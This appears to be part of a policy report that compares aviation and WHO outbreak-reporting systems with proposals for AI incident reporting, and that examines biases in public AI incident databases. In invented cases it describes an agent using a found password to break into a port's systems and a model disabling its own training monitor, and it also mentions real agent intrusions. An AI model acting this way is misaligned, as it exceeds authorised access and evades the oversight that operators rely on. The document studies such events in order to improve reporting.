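African airlines have the highest accident rate, but African countries complete the fewest investigations. Shortages of money and staff explain part of this. Hassan Shahidi, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Reuters that countries usually blame a shortage of qualified investigators. Searle (2026) adds in *The Safety Paradox* that many countries seem to have lost the capacity to investigate accidents because accidents have become so rare. A small country that has one serious crash in 15 years can hardly keep a trained team ready for the next one. An AI body that relied on national investigators would face the same shortage of experts from the start.

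The other common reason is that the answer would embarrass someone. On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China has still not published a final report, and its authorities have reportedly cited national security, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026). The aircraft was American-made, so its flight recorder went to a laboratory in Washington. In May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board released the laboratory's findings in response to a freedom of information request. They show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to "cutoff" at 29,000 feet.

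The findings do not prove who moved the switches or why, as the aviation consultant Tony Stanton cautioned in Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, but he found them hard to reconcile with a mechanical failure. Outsiders learned this four years after the crash, because one country had a transparency law and a second country held a copy of the data. The Annex 13 process had produced a preliminary report and some anniversary statements, the last in 2024.

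Such cases are not rare. The law firm DAC Beachcroft writes that investigations that never produce a full public report disproportionately involve hostile acts, intelligence or defence. It also notes that in some countries the state runs the airline or air traffic control, and would in effect be investigating itself. In a paper to ICAO, ACVFFI (2025), a federation of crash victims' families, pointed out that the duty to investigate comes from Article 26 of the treaty itself, but there is no penalty for breaching it, so compliance depends on a government's willingness.

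ICAO's council responded in March 2026 with an amendment to Annex 13. It includes guidance for countries with a conflict of interest, which can hand an investigation to another country or invite outside observers, and it makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence (ICAO). The changes apply from November 2028. Handing over an investigation remains voluntary, so the amendment will do more to help governments that want a credible report than to constrain those that don't.

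### How much of the safety gain comes from reporting

Flying has become much safer while these systems have been running. Airlines had 3.72 accidents per million flights in 2005 and 1.32 in 2025, a fall of about 65%. IATA attributes the improvement to safety management, technology, training and safety culture, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

Dividing the credit would be very hard. The TWA crash that led to ASRS also led the FAA to require an alarm that warns crews when they are about to hit the ground. Fewer airliners hit mountains afterwards, but nobody can say how many crashes the alarm prevented and how many the reports did. NASA acknowledges that prevented accidents "are unknowable". NASA's list of achievements is also somewhat generous. It traces the beginnings of the collision-avoidance system to ASRS, but engineers had been working on such devices since the 1950s,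 and Congress made them compulsory only after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

Outside Africa, regions that complete more investigations do not have lower accident rates. The Commonwealth of Independent States completes the largest share, yet its accident rate is more than twelve times that of North Asia. Differences in fleets, airports and regulators probably affect accident rates far more. The regional comparison is weak evidence against reporting, because airlines can learn from other regions' reports and a few accidents can change a region's rate.

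Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the others. Here too, it is unclear how much of the difference the audit caused, because airlines that sought one were probably safer to begin with.

Reporting alone probably rarely makes flying safer. Engineers, trainers and regulators learn from reports what to fix, and they learn it earlier than they would from crashes. The sterile cockpit rule depended on reports that showed how often distraction occurred, but it also depended on a regulator that could impose it on every American airline and inspectors who could check compliance. An AI reporting system might collect excellent evidence but change very little if nobody can impose rules and check that they are followed.

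### Which of aviation's conditions hold for AI

Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that AI needs a near-miss system and could take aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach as a guide. Shrishak objected that catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which come too late to prevent the incidents they describe. That is a good reason to want near-miss reports, but whether the approach would work as well for AI depends on conditions that already existed in aviation.

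Common equipment is one condition that AI partly shares. Airlines around the world fly the same few aircraft types, so a fault one airline finds is likely to matter to the rest. Many companies likewise build on the same few AI models, and a developer can correct a model it hosts for all its customers at once, which no aircraft manufacturer can do. But an aircraft type flies for decades, whereas developers replace models within months. A final report that took 17 months, like the one on Yaizu, would describe a model that few people still used. Quick alerts like NASA's would suit AI better than full investigations, at least for faults specific to one model.

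Visibility is a bigger difference. Two crews and a controller witnessed the close call over Yaizu, and radar and several recorders captured it, whereas an AI agent's failure may be neither seen nor recorded. The closest equivalent to aviation's flight data would be automatic logs of every action an agent takes, with software that searches them for problems. Such logs could be more complete than a flight recorder's, since much of what an agent does is already text, but they would not cover models that people download and run privately.

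AI developers and their engineers also have less reason to share near misses than airlines and pilots do. Pilots face the same danger as their passengers, and a crash makes people nervous about every airline, so competitors have reason to help one another avoid one. AI developers would also suffer from a disaster at a rival, through public anger and stricter laws. But an account of a near miss may reveal how a company trains its models or where its security is weak, and the engineer who writes it is in no physical danger from the fault.

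In exchange for reports to ASRS, the FAA could also promise not to suspend the licences pilots need to work. Most people who build or supervise AI systems have no such licence, so a safe harbour for developers would have to waive some other penalty. The independent recipient is easier to copy, because a government could choose an agency with technical experts and no enforcement powers, as the FAA did.

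Aviation's methods suit misalignment and honest mistakes much better than deliberate misuse. ASRS gives no immunity for crimes, and the investigations that governments suppress are often those into crashes that may have been deliberate. A person who misuses an AI system to build a weapon or steal money will not file a voluntary report. A developer or a bank might notice the attempt, but its report would be about someone else's conduct and would probably interest the police as much as the engineers.

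## Getting governments to report outbreaks: the WHO system

Pilots and airlines report near misses to authorities that have power over them. National governments report disease outbreaks, but no authority can fine or suspend a government. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, deals with this through the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on what governments must report and how quickly.

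The current version of the International Health Regulations dates from 2005. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO depended on what governments chose to report. The weakness of this system became obvious when SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China first reported it to WHO in February 2003, after rumours had arrived by other routes. The 2005 rules cover any event that might spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. They took effect in June 2007 and now apply to 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

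### From a clinic to WHO

The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), divides the work among levels of government. Clinics and local officials must be able to notice more illness or death than usual and pass on the details. Regional officials confirm the report and, if it looks urgent, send it to the national government, which should be able to assess it within 48 hours.

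National officials make this assessment with Annex 2, a flow chart. They must always notify WHO of a case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human flu of a new subtype. For cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and several other diseases, and for any other event that might concern other countries, they answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
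3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. Suppose three nurses in a border town die of a fever that no one can identify. Deaths among health staff suggest a serious effect, and an unknown cause makes the event unusual, so the government must report it before any laboratory has named the disease. Under the guidance, officials can also call an event serious when few or no people have fallen ill, as long as the risk is significant, so Annex 2 can cover something close to a near miss.

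Each country has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of the control measures.

The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts only once officials have assessed the event, so a government can delay its notification by delaying its assessment. The 48-hour standard for assessing urgent reports is in an annex on national capacities, not in the duty to notify. India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States proposed adding a 48-hour limit to that duty, according to a WHO compilation (2023), but governments left it out of the text they adopted in 2024.

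### When someone else reports first

WHO may use reports from other sources, such as newspapers and doctors, without waiting for the government concerned. Other governments should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller. WHO then asks the government of the country where the event seems to be happening to verify the report. That government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows.

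WHO cannot send inspectors into a country without its consent, but it can offer to help assess the outbreak. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share its information with other countries. Even so, governments often miss the 24-hour deadline for replying to WHO's verification requests. In 2025, they met it for only 61% of 255 requests (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*).

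WHO generally keeps a government's confidential reports to itself until certain conditions apply, for example when it has confirmed international spread or declared an emergency. This makes it easier for a government to report early, but neighbouring countries may have to wait for the warning.

Sometimes it is unclear which government should report an outbreak. In spring 2026, hantavirus broke out on the M/V Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship. Thirteen people fell ill, and three of them died. The United Kingdom notified WHO, the Netherlands took in evacuees and Cabo Verde helped to evacuate patients, according to a speech in Rev's *World Health Assembly in Geneva*. The system worked because one government reported the outbreak without waiting to settle which of them should.

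### Declaring an emergency

WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts. If the government still disagrees after 48 hours, the process continues without its consent. Declaring an emergency allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO extends them.

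Governments amended the IHR on 1 June 2024. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. They also changed "may" to "should" in the rule on WHO sharing information about a government that refuses help.

The amendments did not need ratification and took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not objected by 19 July, except four that had a later timetable because they had rejected an earlier change. Eleven states rejected the amendments and two entered reservations. According to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, the United States was among those that rejected them, and most of the others cited national sovereignty.

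An AI body could copy this opt-out rule, since far more states will accept a text by doing nothing than by passing a law. But the rule cannot bind a state that wants to opt out, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, has already opted out of the health amendments.

### How a rumour becomes an event

WHO looks for outbreaks itself by searching news and other informal sources for signs of unusual illness, a practice called event-based surveillance. Its main tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), software that collects official and unofficial material from the internet and sorts it by topic. EIOS processed up to 200,000 articles a day at the worst point of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022). More than 110 member states also use the software, and WHO added more AI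 functions to it in October 2025.

Suppose a local newspaper reports that several miners have died of a bleeding disease. EIOS collects the article and groups it with others on the same subject. An analyst discards duplicates and obvious errors, sees that the cause is unknown and asks WHO's country office whether it has heard anything. WHO then asks the government's focal point to verify the story. If the government confirms the deaths, WHO classes the rumour as a verified event and assesses the risk. WHO can post the event on a secure website for focal points and later publish it in its *Disease Outbreak News*.

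Few of the items WHO collects lead to a verified event. In a typical month, it retrieves 9 million pieces of information, scans 60,000 signals and finds about 1,000 of them relevant. It highlights 40 events and verifies 35 new ones. According to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026), the new signals in the third week of June 2026 included a missing radioactive source and contaminated infant formula as well as yellow fever and measles.

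Software makes the first steps easy, but people still have to judge the signals and telephone ministries. A committee that oversees WHO's emergency work was worried about a 23% loss of emergency staff, according to Ramakrishnan.

### How long reports take

The longest data series, from *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016), covers 347 outbreaks reported in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*. The study searched other records for the earliest trace of each outbreak. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public announcement and 49 days to WHO's own report. The median time to discovery was 27 days in Africa and 5 days in the Western Pacific.

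After the 2005 rules took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. The time to public announcement showed no statistically significant change. The faster discovery may have had other causes, because the improvement looks larger if the researchers divide the data at 2005, two years before the rules applied. The shock of SARS and the spread of the internet could explain much of it. The study leaves out outbreaks that never reached WHO's news page, so it probably understates how long governments can stay silent.

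*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) gives more recent data that separate detection from notification. It covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, although many records lacked a date. The median time to detection fell from 14 days to 4, but the median time from detection to notifying WHO rose from 1 day to 4. Perhaps officials who noticed outbreaks sooner had weaker evidence and waited for laboratory results before reporting.

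*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 4 days to detection and less than a day to notification in 83 African outbreaks in 2024. But notification here meant a report within the country, so the figure does not show that governments had become quicker to tell WHO.

Governments and researchers now often measure speed against the 7-1-7 target, which public health experts proposed in 2021. Under the target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within 1 day and complete a set of early responses within another 7. WHO adopted the target in its current work programme. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) tested it on events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria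 and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Thailand's national records.

| Study | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Responded in 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 (Bochner and colleagues) | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 (Watakulsin and colleagues) | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

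The two results are not strictly comparable, because officials in the five countries chose which events to study, but they show that even a well-organised country misses the full target about half the time. Officials can still use the target to see which step was slow. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and a stricter deadline for notifying WHO would not have helped with that.

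### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19

The largest Ebola epidemic on record probably began with a small boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou, who fell ill in late December 2013. For months, doctors mistook the disease for other illnesses. A laboratory in France identified the virus in March 2014, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. It did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, by which time 932 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

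In 2015, an independent panel that reviewed WHO's response called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable. It also found nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, which hurt the affected countries. The panel proposed an intermediate level of alert so that WHO could raise concern before an event met the criteria for an emergency. In 2024, governments instead added a level above the emergency.

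COVID-19 moved much faster. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019, and doctors there noticed the unusual pneumonia that month. On 30 December the city's health authority sent hospitals internal notices, which leaked. ProMED, an email service where experts share outbreak reports, circulated the news that night. WHO's office in China found a public statement by the Wuhan authority on 31 December, and WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January. It received the information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when 18 other countries had cases.

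The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, when its expert committee first met. The panel called February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. It recommended letting WHO publish what it knows about an outbreak without a government's approval and investigate on site at short notice. A separate committee reviewing the IHR put more of the blame on governments that had not carried out the existing rules.

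The 2024 amendments did not give WHO the powers that the Independent Panel wanted. WHO must still consult the affected government before it acts on an unofficial report, and it cannot enter a country without consent. Stronger powers might have saved several days in early January 2020, but they would not have prevented the delay in February, when every government had the warning.

### Why governments stay silent

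Countries that report an outbreak can lose trade and tourism within days. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later called Omicron, which its scientists had identified unusually quickly. Other countries soon banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its ability to detect new variants. The International Health Regulations require governments to justify restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice, but WHO cannot force a government to lift a restriction.

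Businesses have the same worry. None of the Thai hotel outbreaks in Watakulsin and colleagues' study met the full 7-1-7 target. Hotels have an obvious reason to keep quiet about sick guests, although guests who leave before seeing a doctor would also make an outbreak hard to follow.

Some governments fear embarrassment more than lost trade. Tanzania stopped publishing COVID-19 figures in the spring of 2020, while its president at the time played down the disease. In January 2025 WHO announced suspected cases there of Marburg, a virus related to Ebola. The health minister said tests had come back negative, but within a week the president confirmed the outbreak. WHO's announcement probably made it harder for the government to stay silent.

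Often, however, the government does not know about an outbreak. In 2024, confirming a polio outbreak in Africa took a median of 47 days from the collection of a sample, according to Moussana and colleagues. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some areas first reported cases in June, although patients there had developed symptoms in early May. WHO blamed insecurity and shortages of staff, transport and laboratory capacity. Penalties for late reporting would do little to help a government that needs laboratories and trained people.

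When a government does know, a simple model shows what might persuade it to report. Let L be the trade and travel it loses once the outbreak is public, and A the value of the help it receives for reporting. Let p be the chance that someone else reveals the outbreak, and E the extra damage to a government caught hiding it. Reporting costs the government less than silence when

L − A < p × (L + E)

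If L is $100 million, A is $10 million and E is $50 million, reporting is the better choice for the government only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. If the help is worth $40 million, the threshold falls to 40%. In the model, then, aid and a second source of information can partly replace each other. The model leaves out the growth of an uncontrolled outbreak, which would add to the government's losses from staying silent.

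In public health, outbreak reports commonly come from non-governmental sources as well as governments. Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, traced the first public report of 266 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Non-governmental sources were first in 39% of cases. Their reports came a median of 23 days after the outbreak began, compared with 33 days for governments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Governments became faster over the period. Competition from non-governmental sources may have contributed, though the researchers could not test this.

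For AI, the second source might be a customer, a company whose computers an agent enters, or a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Each could discourage a developer from staying silent, but only about failures that outsiders can see.

### An AI incident under Annex 2

In this invented case, a developer in country A sells an AI agent to a shipping company in country B. The company tells the agent to reduce waiting times. The agent finds a password in an old email, uses it to log in to the computers of a port in country C, and moves the company's ships to the front of the queue. Port staff notice that night and restore the schedule. There is no damage, but a worse error could have closed the port.

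The four questions need only small changes to apply to AI. "Public health" becomes harm to people or important services, and "travel or trade" becomes restrictions on an AI product. The table applies the questions to the port and to two other invented events. In one, an update in 40 countries makes a popular chatbot end its answers in verse. In the other, an unreleased model switches off the program that monitors its training, and the developer's engineers notice the next day.

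| Adapted question | Agent in the port | Chatbot writing verse | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious, or could it have been? | Yes | No | Open to dispute |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of spread to other countries? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Might other countries restrict the product? | Perhaps | No | No |
| Must the government notify? | Yes | Yes | Only if officials count the possible harm as serious |

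Annex 2 gives a sensible result for the port, largely because its criteria include what could have happened. Its results for the other two cases are poor. An international body would receive a report of the harmless verse but might not receive one about the model that disabled its monitor, which is a much better warning of misalignment.

The question about spread is the hardest to apply to AI. A virus needs time to travel, so officials can look at where patients have been and judge whether it is likely to cross a border. A popular AI model is in dozens of countries on the day of its release, so any fault in it has already spread. Nearly every new fault in such a model would count as both unusual and international, which is enough for notification. For an unreleased model, by contrast, the risk of spread depends on what the developer does next.

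Novelty is a better criterion, but only for the first few events. If agents enter other companies' systems every week, the behaviour is no longer unexpected, although it may have become more dangerous. Annex 2 deals with this by listing diseases that officials must always report or assess. An AI reporting system would need a similar list of behaviours, which could come from the escalation criteria written for AI.

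The question about restrictions would be the hardest to answer honestly. Officials in country A would have to judge whether foreign governments might block a product that earns their country money. The health version of the question creates a similar conflict of interest, but for most governments, no one company's sales depend on the answer.

Annex 2 also assumes that an event belongs to one country, since the IHR has each state report events within its own territory. Here, country C has the port, country B has the agent's logs and country A has the developer that can explain and correct the agent's behaviour. Each could reasonably expect another to report. The simplest solution is to let any of them report the event and require the other two to answer questions within 24 hours, much as WHO asks a government to verify a rumour.

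Even then, country A's government may have no information to send. A health ministry can usually get it from public hospitals and laboratories, but an AI model's records belong to a private company. Unless national law requires the developer to hand them over, the government can meet the 24-hour deadline only by replying that it does not know.

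## Counting AI incidents from public sources

While AI developers keep most records of their failures private, outsiders counting AI incidents have to rely on public information. Three free sources do this on a large scale. The AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans the news automatically. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run the AI Incident Tracker, which sorts the database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity.

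### How the lists grow

Sean McGregor began work on the database in late 2018 because companies kept making the same mistakes with AI, he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Editors review each submission, usually a news article, and either add it to an existing incident or open a new one, so 20 articles about one robotaxi crash count as one incident. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than from companies or governments.

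By mid-November 2026, the incident IDs on the AI Incident Database's home page had reached 1828. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), editors added 109 IDs between February and April and 148 between May and July. They added about 210 more in the next three and a half months.

The OECD's monitor uses a news service that collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model then removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated news. The software then labels each article separately and changes the event's label if most of its articles got a different one. Another model writes a summary from three leading articles and records details such as the country and the type of harm. To avoid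 duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of roughly 28 a day. The monitor's total is more than ten times the database's, partly because it covers far more news and includes hazards, and partly because its software makes mistakes. One entry dated 1 December combined real attacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and the software labelled the whole entry an incident with actual harm. Another entry that day covered what appears to be the same Canadian breach.

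MIT's tracker adds no incidents of its own, so adding its total to the database's would count the same incidents twice. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified entries. The database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. The tracker is useful because it uses a language model to classify every entry.

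A small pilot study in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how reliable such labels are by having two experts independently classify ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classification schemes, but only after the researchers had improved its instructions using the same ten incidents. Because experts disagree this much about severity, charts of severity over time are a rough guide at best.

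### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has also designed a form that governments could use to collect reports directly. To design it, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the database and the monitor. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

| Group | Mandatory criteria | Optional criteria |
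|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant AI principles |
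| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | The system's task; its highest level of autonomy |
| Other information | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

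A valid report can omit the name of the AI system, its developer and the date. This helps a fraud victim who doesn't know which model the criminals used, but an engineer could do little with such a report. An international body that wanted to warn a model's other users would have to require the model's name and version, at least in reports from companies.

The form can record near misses, because its severity scale starts at "hazard". It has no field for when or how somebody noticed the event, so nobody can calculate the detection lag from it. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a chart of the time between each incident and its first published report, but that time combines the detection lag with the disclosure lag. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit reports through its monitor.

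### What never reaches the lists

Near misses rarely make the news. In one exception in the database, from February 2026, a hospital alert, apparently from an AI system, could have led to unsuitable treatment for a dialysis patient, but a clinician intervened.

Of the first 17 entries dated 1 December, the monitor labelled six as hazards, and in five of those nothing had almost gone wrong. The five were a warning from Denmark's central bank, a warning from a British regulator, a credit rating agency's stress test, a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a crash in asset prices, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Counting the monitor's hazards as near misses would therefore greatly overstate how many near misses it records.

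The tracker includes almost no events inside laboratories. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only 2% of the tracker's incidents happened before an AI system's release. Events during testing are more likely to become public when they affect outsiders. In Incident 1828, for example, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs in late October 2026 tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, which published an account. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved, so other companies cannot tell from the account whether they use them.

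Companies know about many failures that they do not publish. According to McGregor, this is because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies keep user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents, and these files probably contain many of the near misses that are absent from public sources.

Public incident collections also miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents drawn from three public collections and involving children, notes that emotional dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event that anyone could report. All the accounts it used came from journalists, litigants, regulators or companies, and none came from a child.

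### Bias by language, country and attention

The same study found that the three collections relied mostly on English-language sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. Neither study measured how large the bias is, but an experience at the AI Incident Database gives some idea.

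In spring 2026 Daniel Atherton, an editor there, noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Kosovo is unlikely to have a tenth of the world's AI incidents, and a similar search in almost any other small country would probably find cases missing from the database.

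*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 result that a natural disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents. If coverage of them is even a fraction as biased, a new kind of AI failure could spread through several African countries before a system that relied on the international press detected it.

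The editors' choice of which incidents to process can also hide a change in danger. Cases involving agents or cyberattacks made up 11% of the incidents added to the database between February and April 2026, but only 7% of those added between May and July, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The share fell partly because the editors were catching up on Kosovo cases and older robotaxi accidents, and because several agent cases from late July missed the batch's cutoff. The editors' categories also changed slightly. A fall in the share is therefore not reliable evidence that the danger is receding.

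### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Reports of AI incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for 2025 had passed that for 2024 by October, according to Booth (2026). This could mean more danger, more use or more coverage. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes all three:

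published incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share published

In the following invented example, the count doubles for a different reason in each row after the first.

| What changed | Uses (millions) | Incidents per million uses | Share published | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 20 | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| More coverage | 10 | 100 | 20% | 200 |
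| More danger | 10 | 200 | 10% | 200 |

To tell whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous or just more widely used, an analyst needs to divide the number of incidents by the number of times one could have happened. For chatbots, the second number might be the number of conversations. For agents, it should be the number of tasks in which the agent had access that let it do damage, such as permission to delete files. Developers and cloud providers have much of this information but seldom publish it.

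Even with a perfect denominator, a rising incident rate could reflect more coverage rather than more danger. To tell the two apart, analysts need to estimate the share of incidents that become public. They could compare two independent samples, as biologists do to count fish. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The first list includes half of the second, so it probably includes about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 200. But the method assumes that the lists are independent. The database and the monitor both depend on journalists and miss many of the same events, so comparing them would underestimate the total. A list from insurers or hospitals would be a better second sample.

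Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid the problem by comparing trends. If journalists always catch a tenth of cases, the published count grows at the same rate as the true number, so an analyst can compare that growth with the growth in use. If harm grows faster than use while use is steady or growing, they call the harm escalating. If use grows but harm per use does not, they call it mitigating. They don't classify a harm when experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. This is sensible, but the comparison fails if the share of cases that journalists catch changes, as it probably does when a subject becomes fashionable.

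The paper's test case was conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. A single company statement can therefore change such an estimate more than thousands of unreported cases.

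The OECD measures AI incidents as a share of AI news, and that share has fallen. This corrects for general interest in AI, but not for how much people use it. A wave of articles about AI companies' profits would lower the share even if AI were no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) has the same limitation. It sorts entries into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage, some come and go, and others are declining. A theme such as privacy could lose share while the number of privacy incidents increased.

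*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds that incidents have declined relative to usage. It also warns that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine, so the measured rate could fall even if AI had become no safer.

Changes in method can also distort trends. The OECD replaced its older software with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries, so a jump in recorded incidents around that date could come from the change in software. In aviation, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines accident records from many countries, notes that American investigators removed minor cases from before 2001, so the mix of accidents in their records changes for reasons unrelated to safety.

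### How long three reports take

A body that wants early warning needs enough reports of the same kind to recognise a pattern, but it does not need to know the total number of incidents. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how long collecting enough reports might take.

Let λ be the number of near misses of one kind each month, d the share that somebody notices, and r the share of those that somebody reports. Reports then arrive at a rate of λ × d × r a month, and the expected wait for k reports is

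wait = k / (λ × d × r)

Suppose there are four near misses a month, operators notice a quarter of them, and they report a fifth of what they notice. They then file 4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.2 reports a month, or one every five months, so three reports take 15 months. The table also shows how many near misses will have happened, on average, by the third report. Its third row uses the 91% reporting rate that Wei and Heim cite for wildlife collisions with aircraft.

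| Share noticed (d) | Share of those reported (r) | Wait for three reports (months) | Near misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 15 | 60 |
| 25% | 80% | 3.8 | 15 |
| 25% | 91% | 3.3 | 13 |
| 50% | 20% | 7.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.9 | 7.5 |

With the poorest reporting, the wait for three reports is longer than the nine-month average delay of a yearly assessment, although that delay starts only when a finding is public. The wait also varies widely. If near misses happen independently at a steady rate, there is about a one-in-seven chance that three reports will take more than two years.

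Doubling the share of near misses that operators notice shortens the wait exactly as much as doubling the share of noticed near misses that they report. A body that has already persuaded companies to report most of what they see should therefore turn to monitoring. Raising the reported share from 80% to 91% shortens the wait by about two weeks, while raising the noticed share from a quarter to half shortens it by almost two months.

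The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful because the use of agents is growing. If the rate of near misses doubled every six months, three reports would take about eight months instead of 15. This would not be an improvement, because about 60 near misses would still happen before the third report. That number depends only on the share of near misses that people notice and report.

The model also assumes that an analyst recognises that the three reports describe the same problem. A bank, a hospital and a shop may describe the same fault in different words. If analysts recognise only half of the relevant reports, the wait doubles to 30 months. But one detailed report can be enough. The near miss before the 1974 TWA crash might have been enough if other airlines had heard of it.

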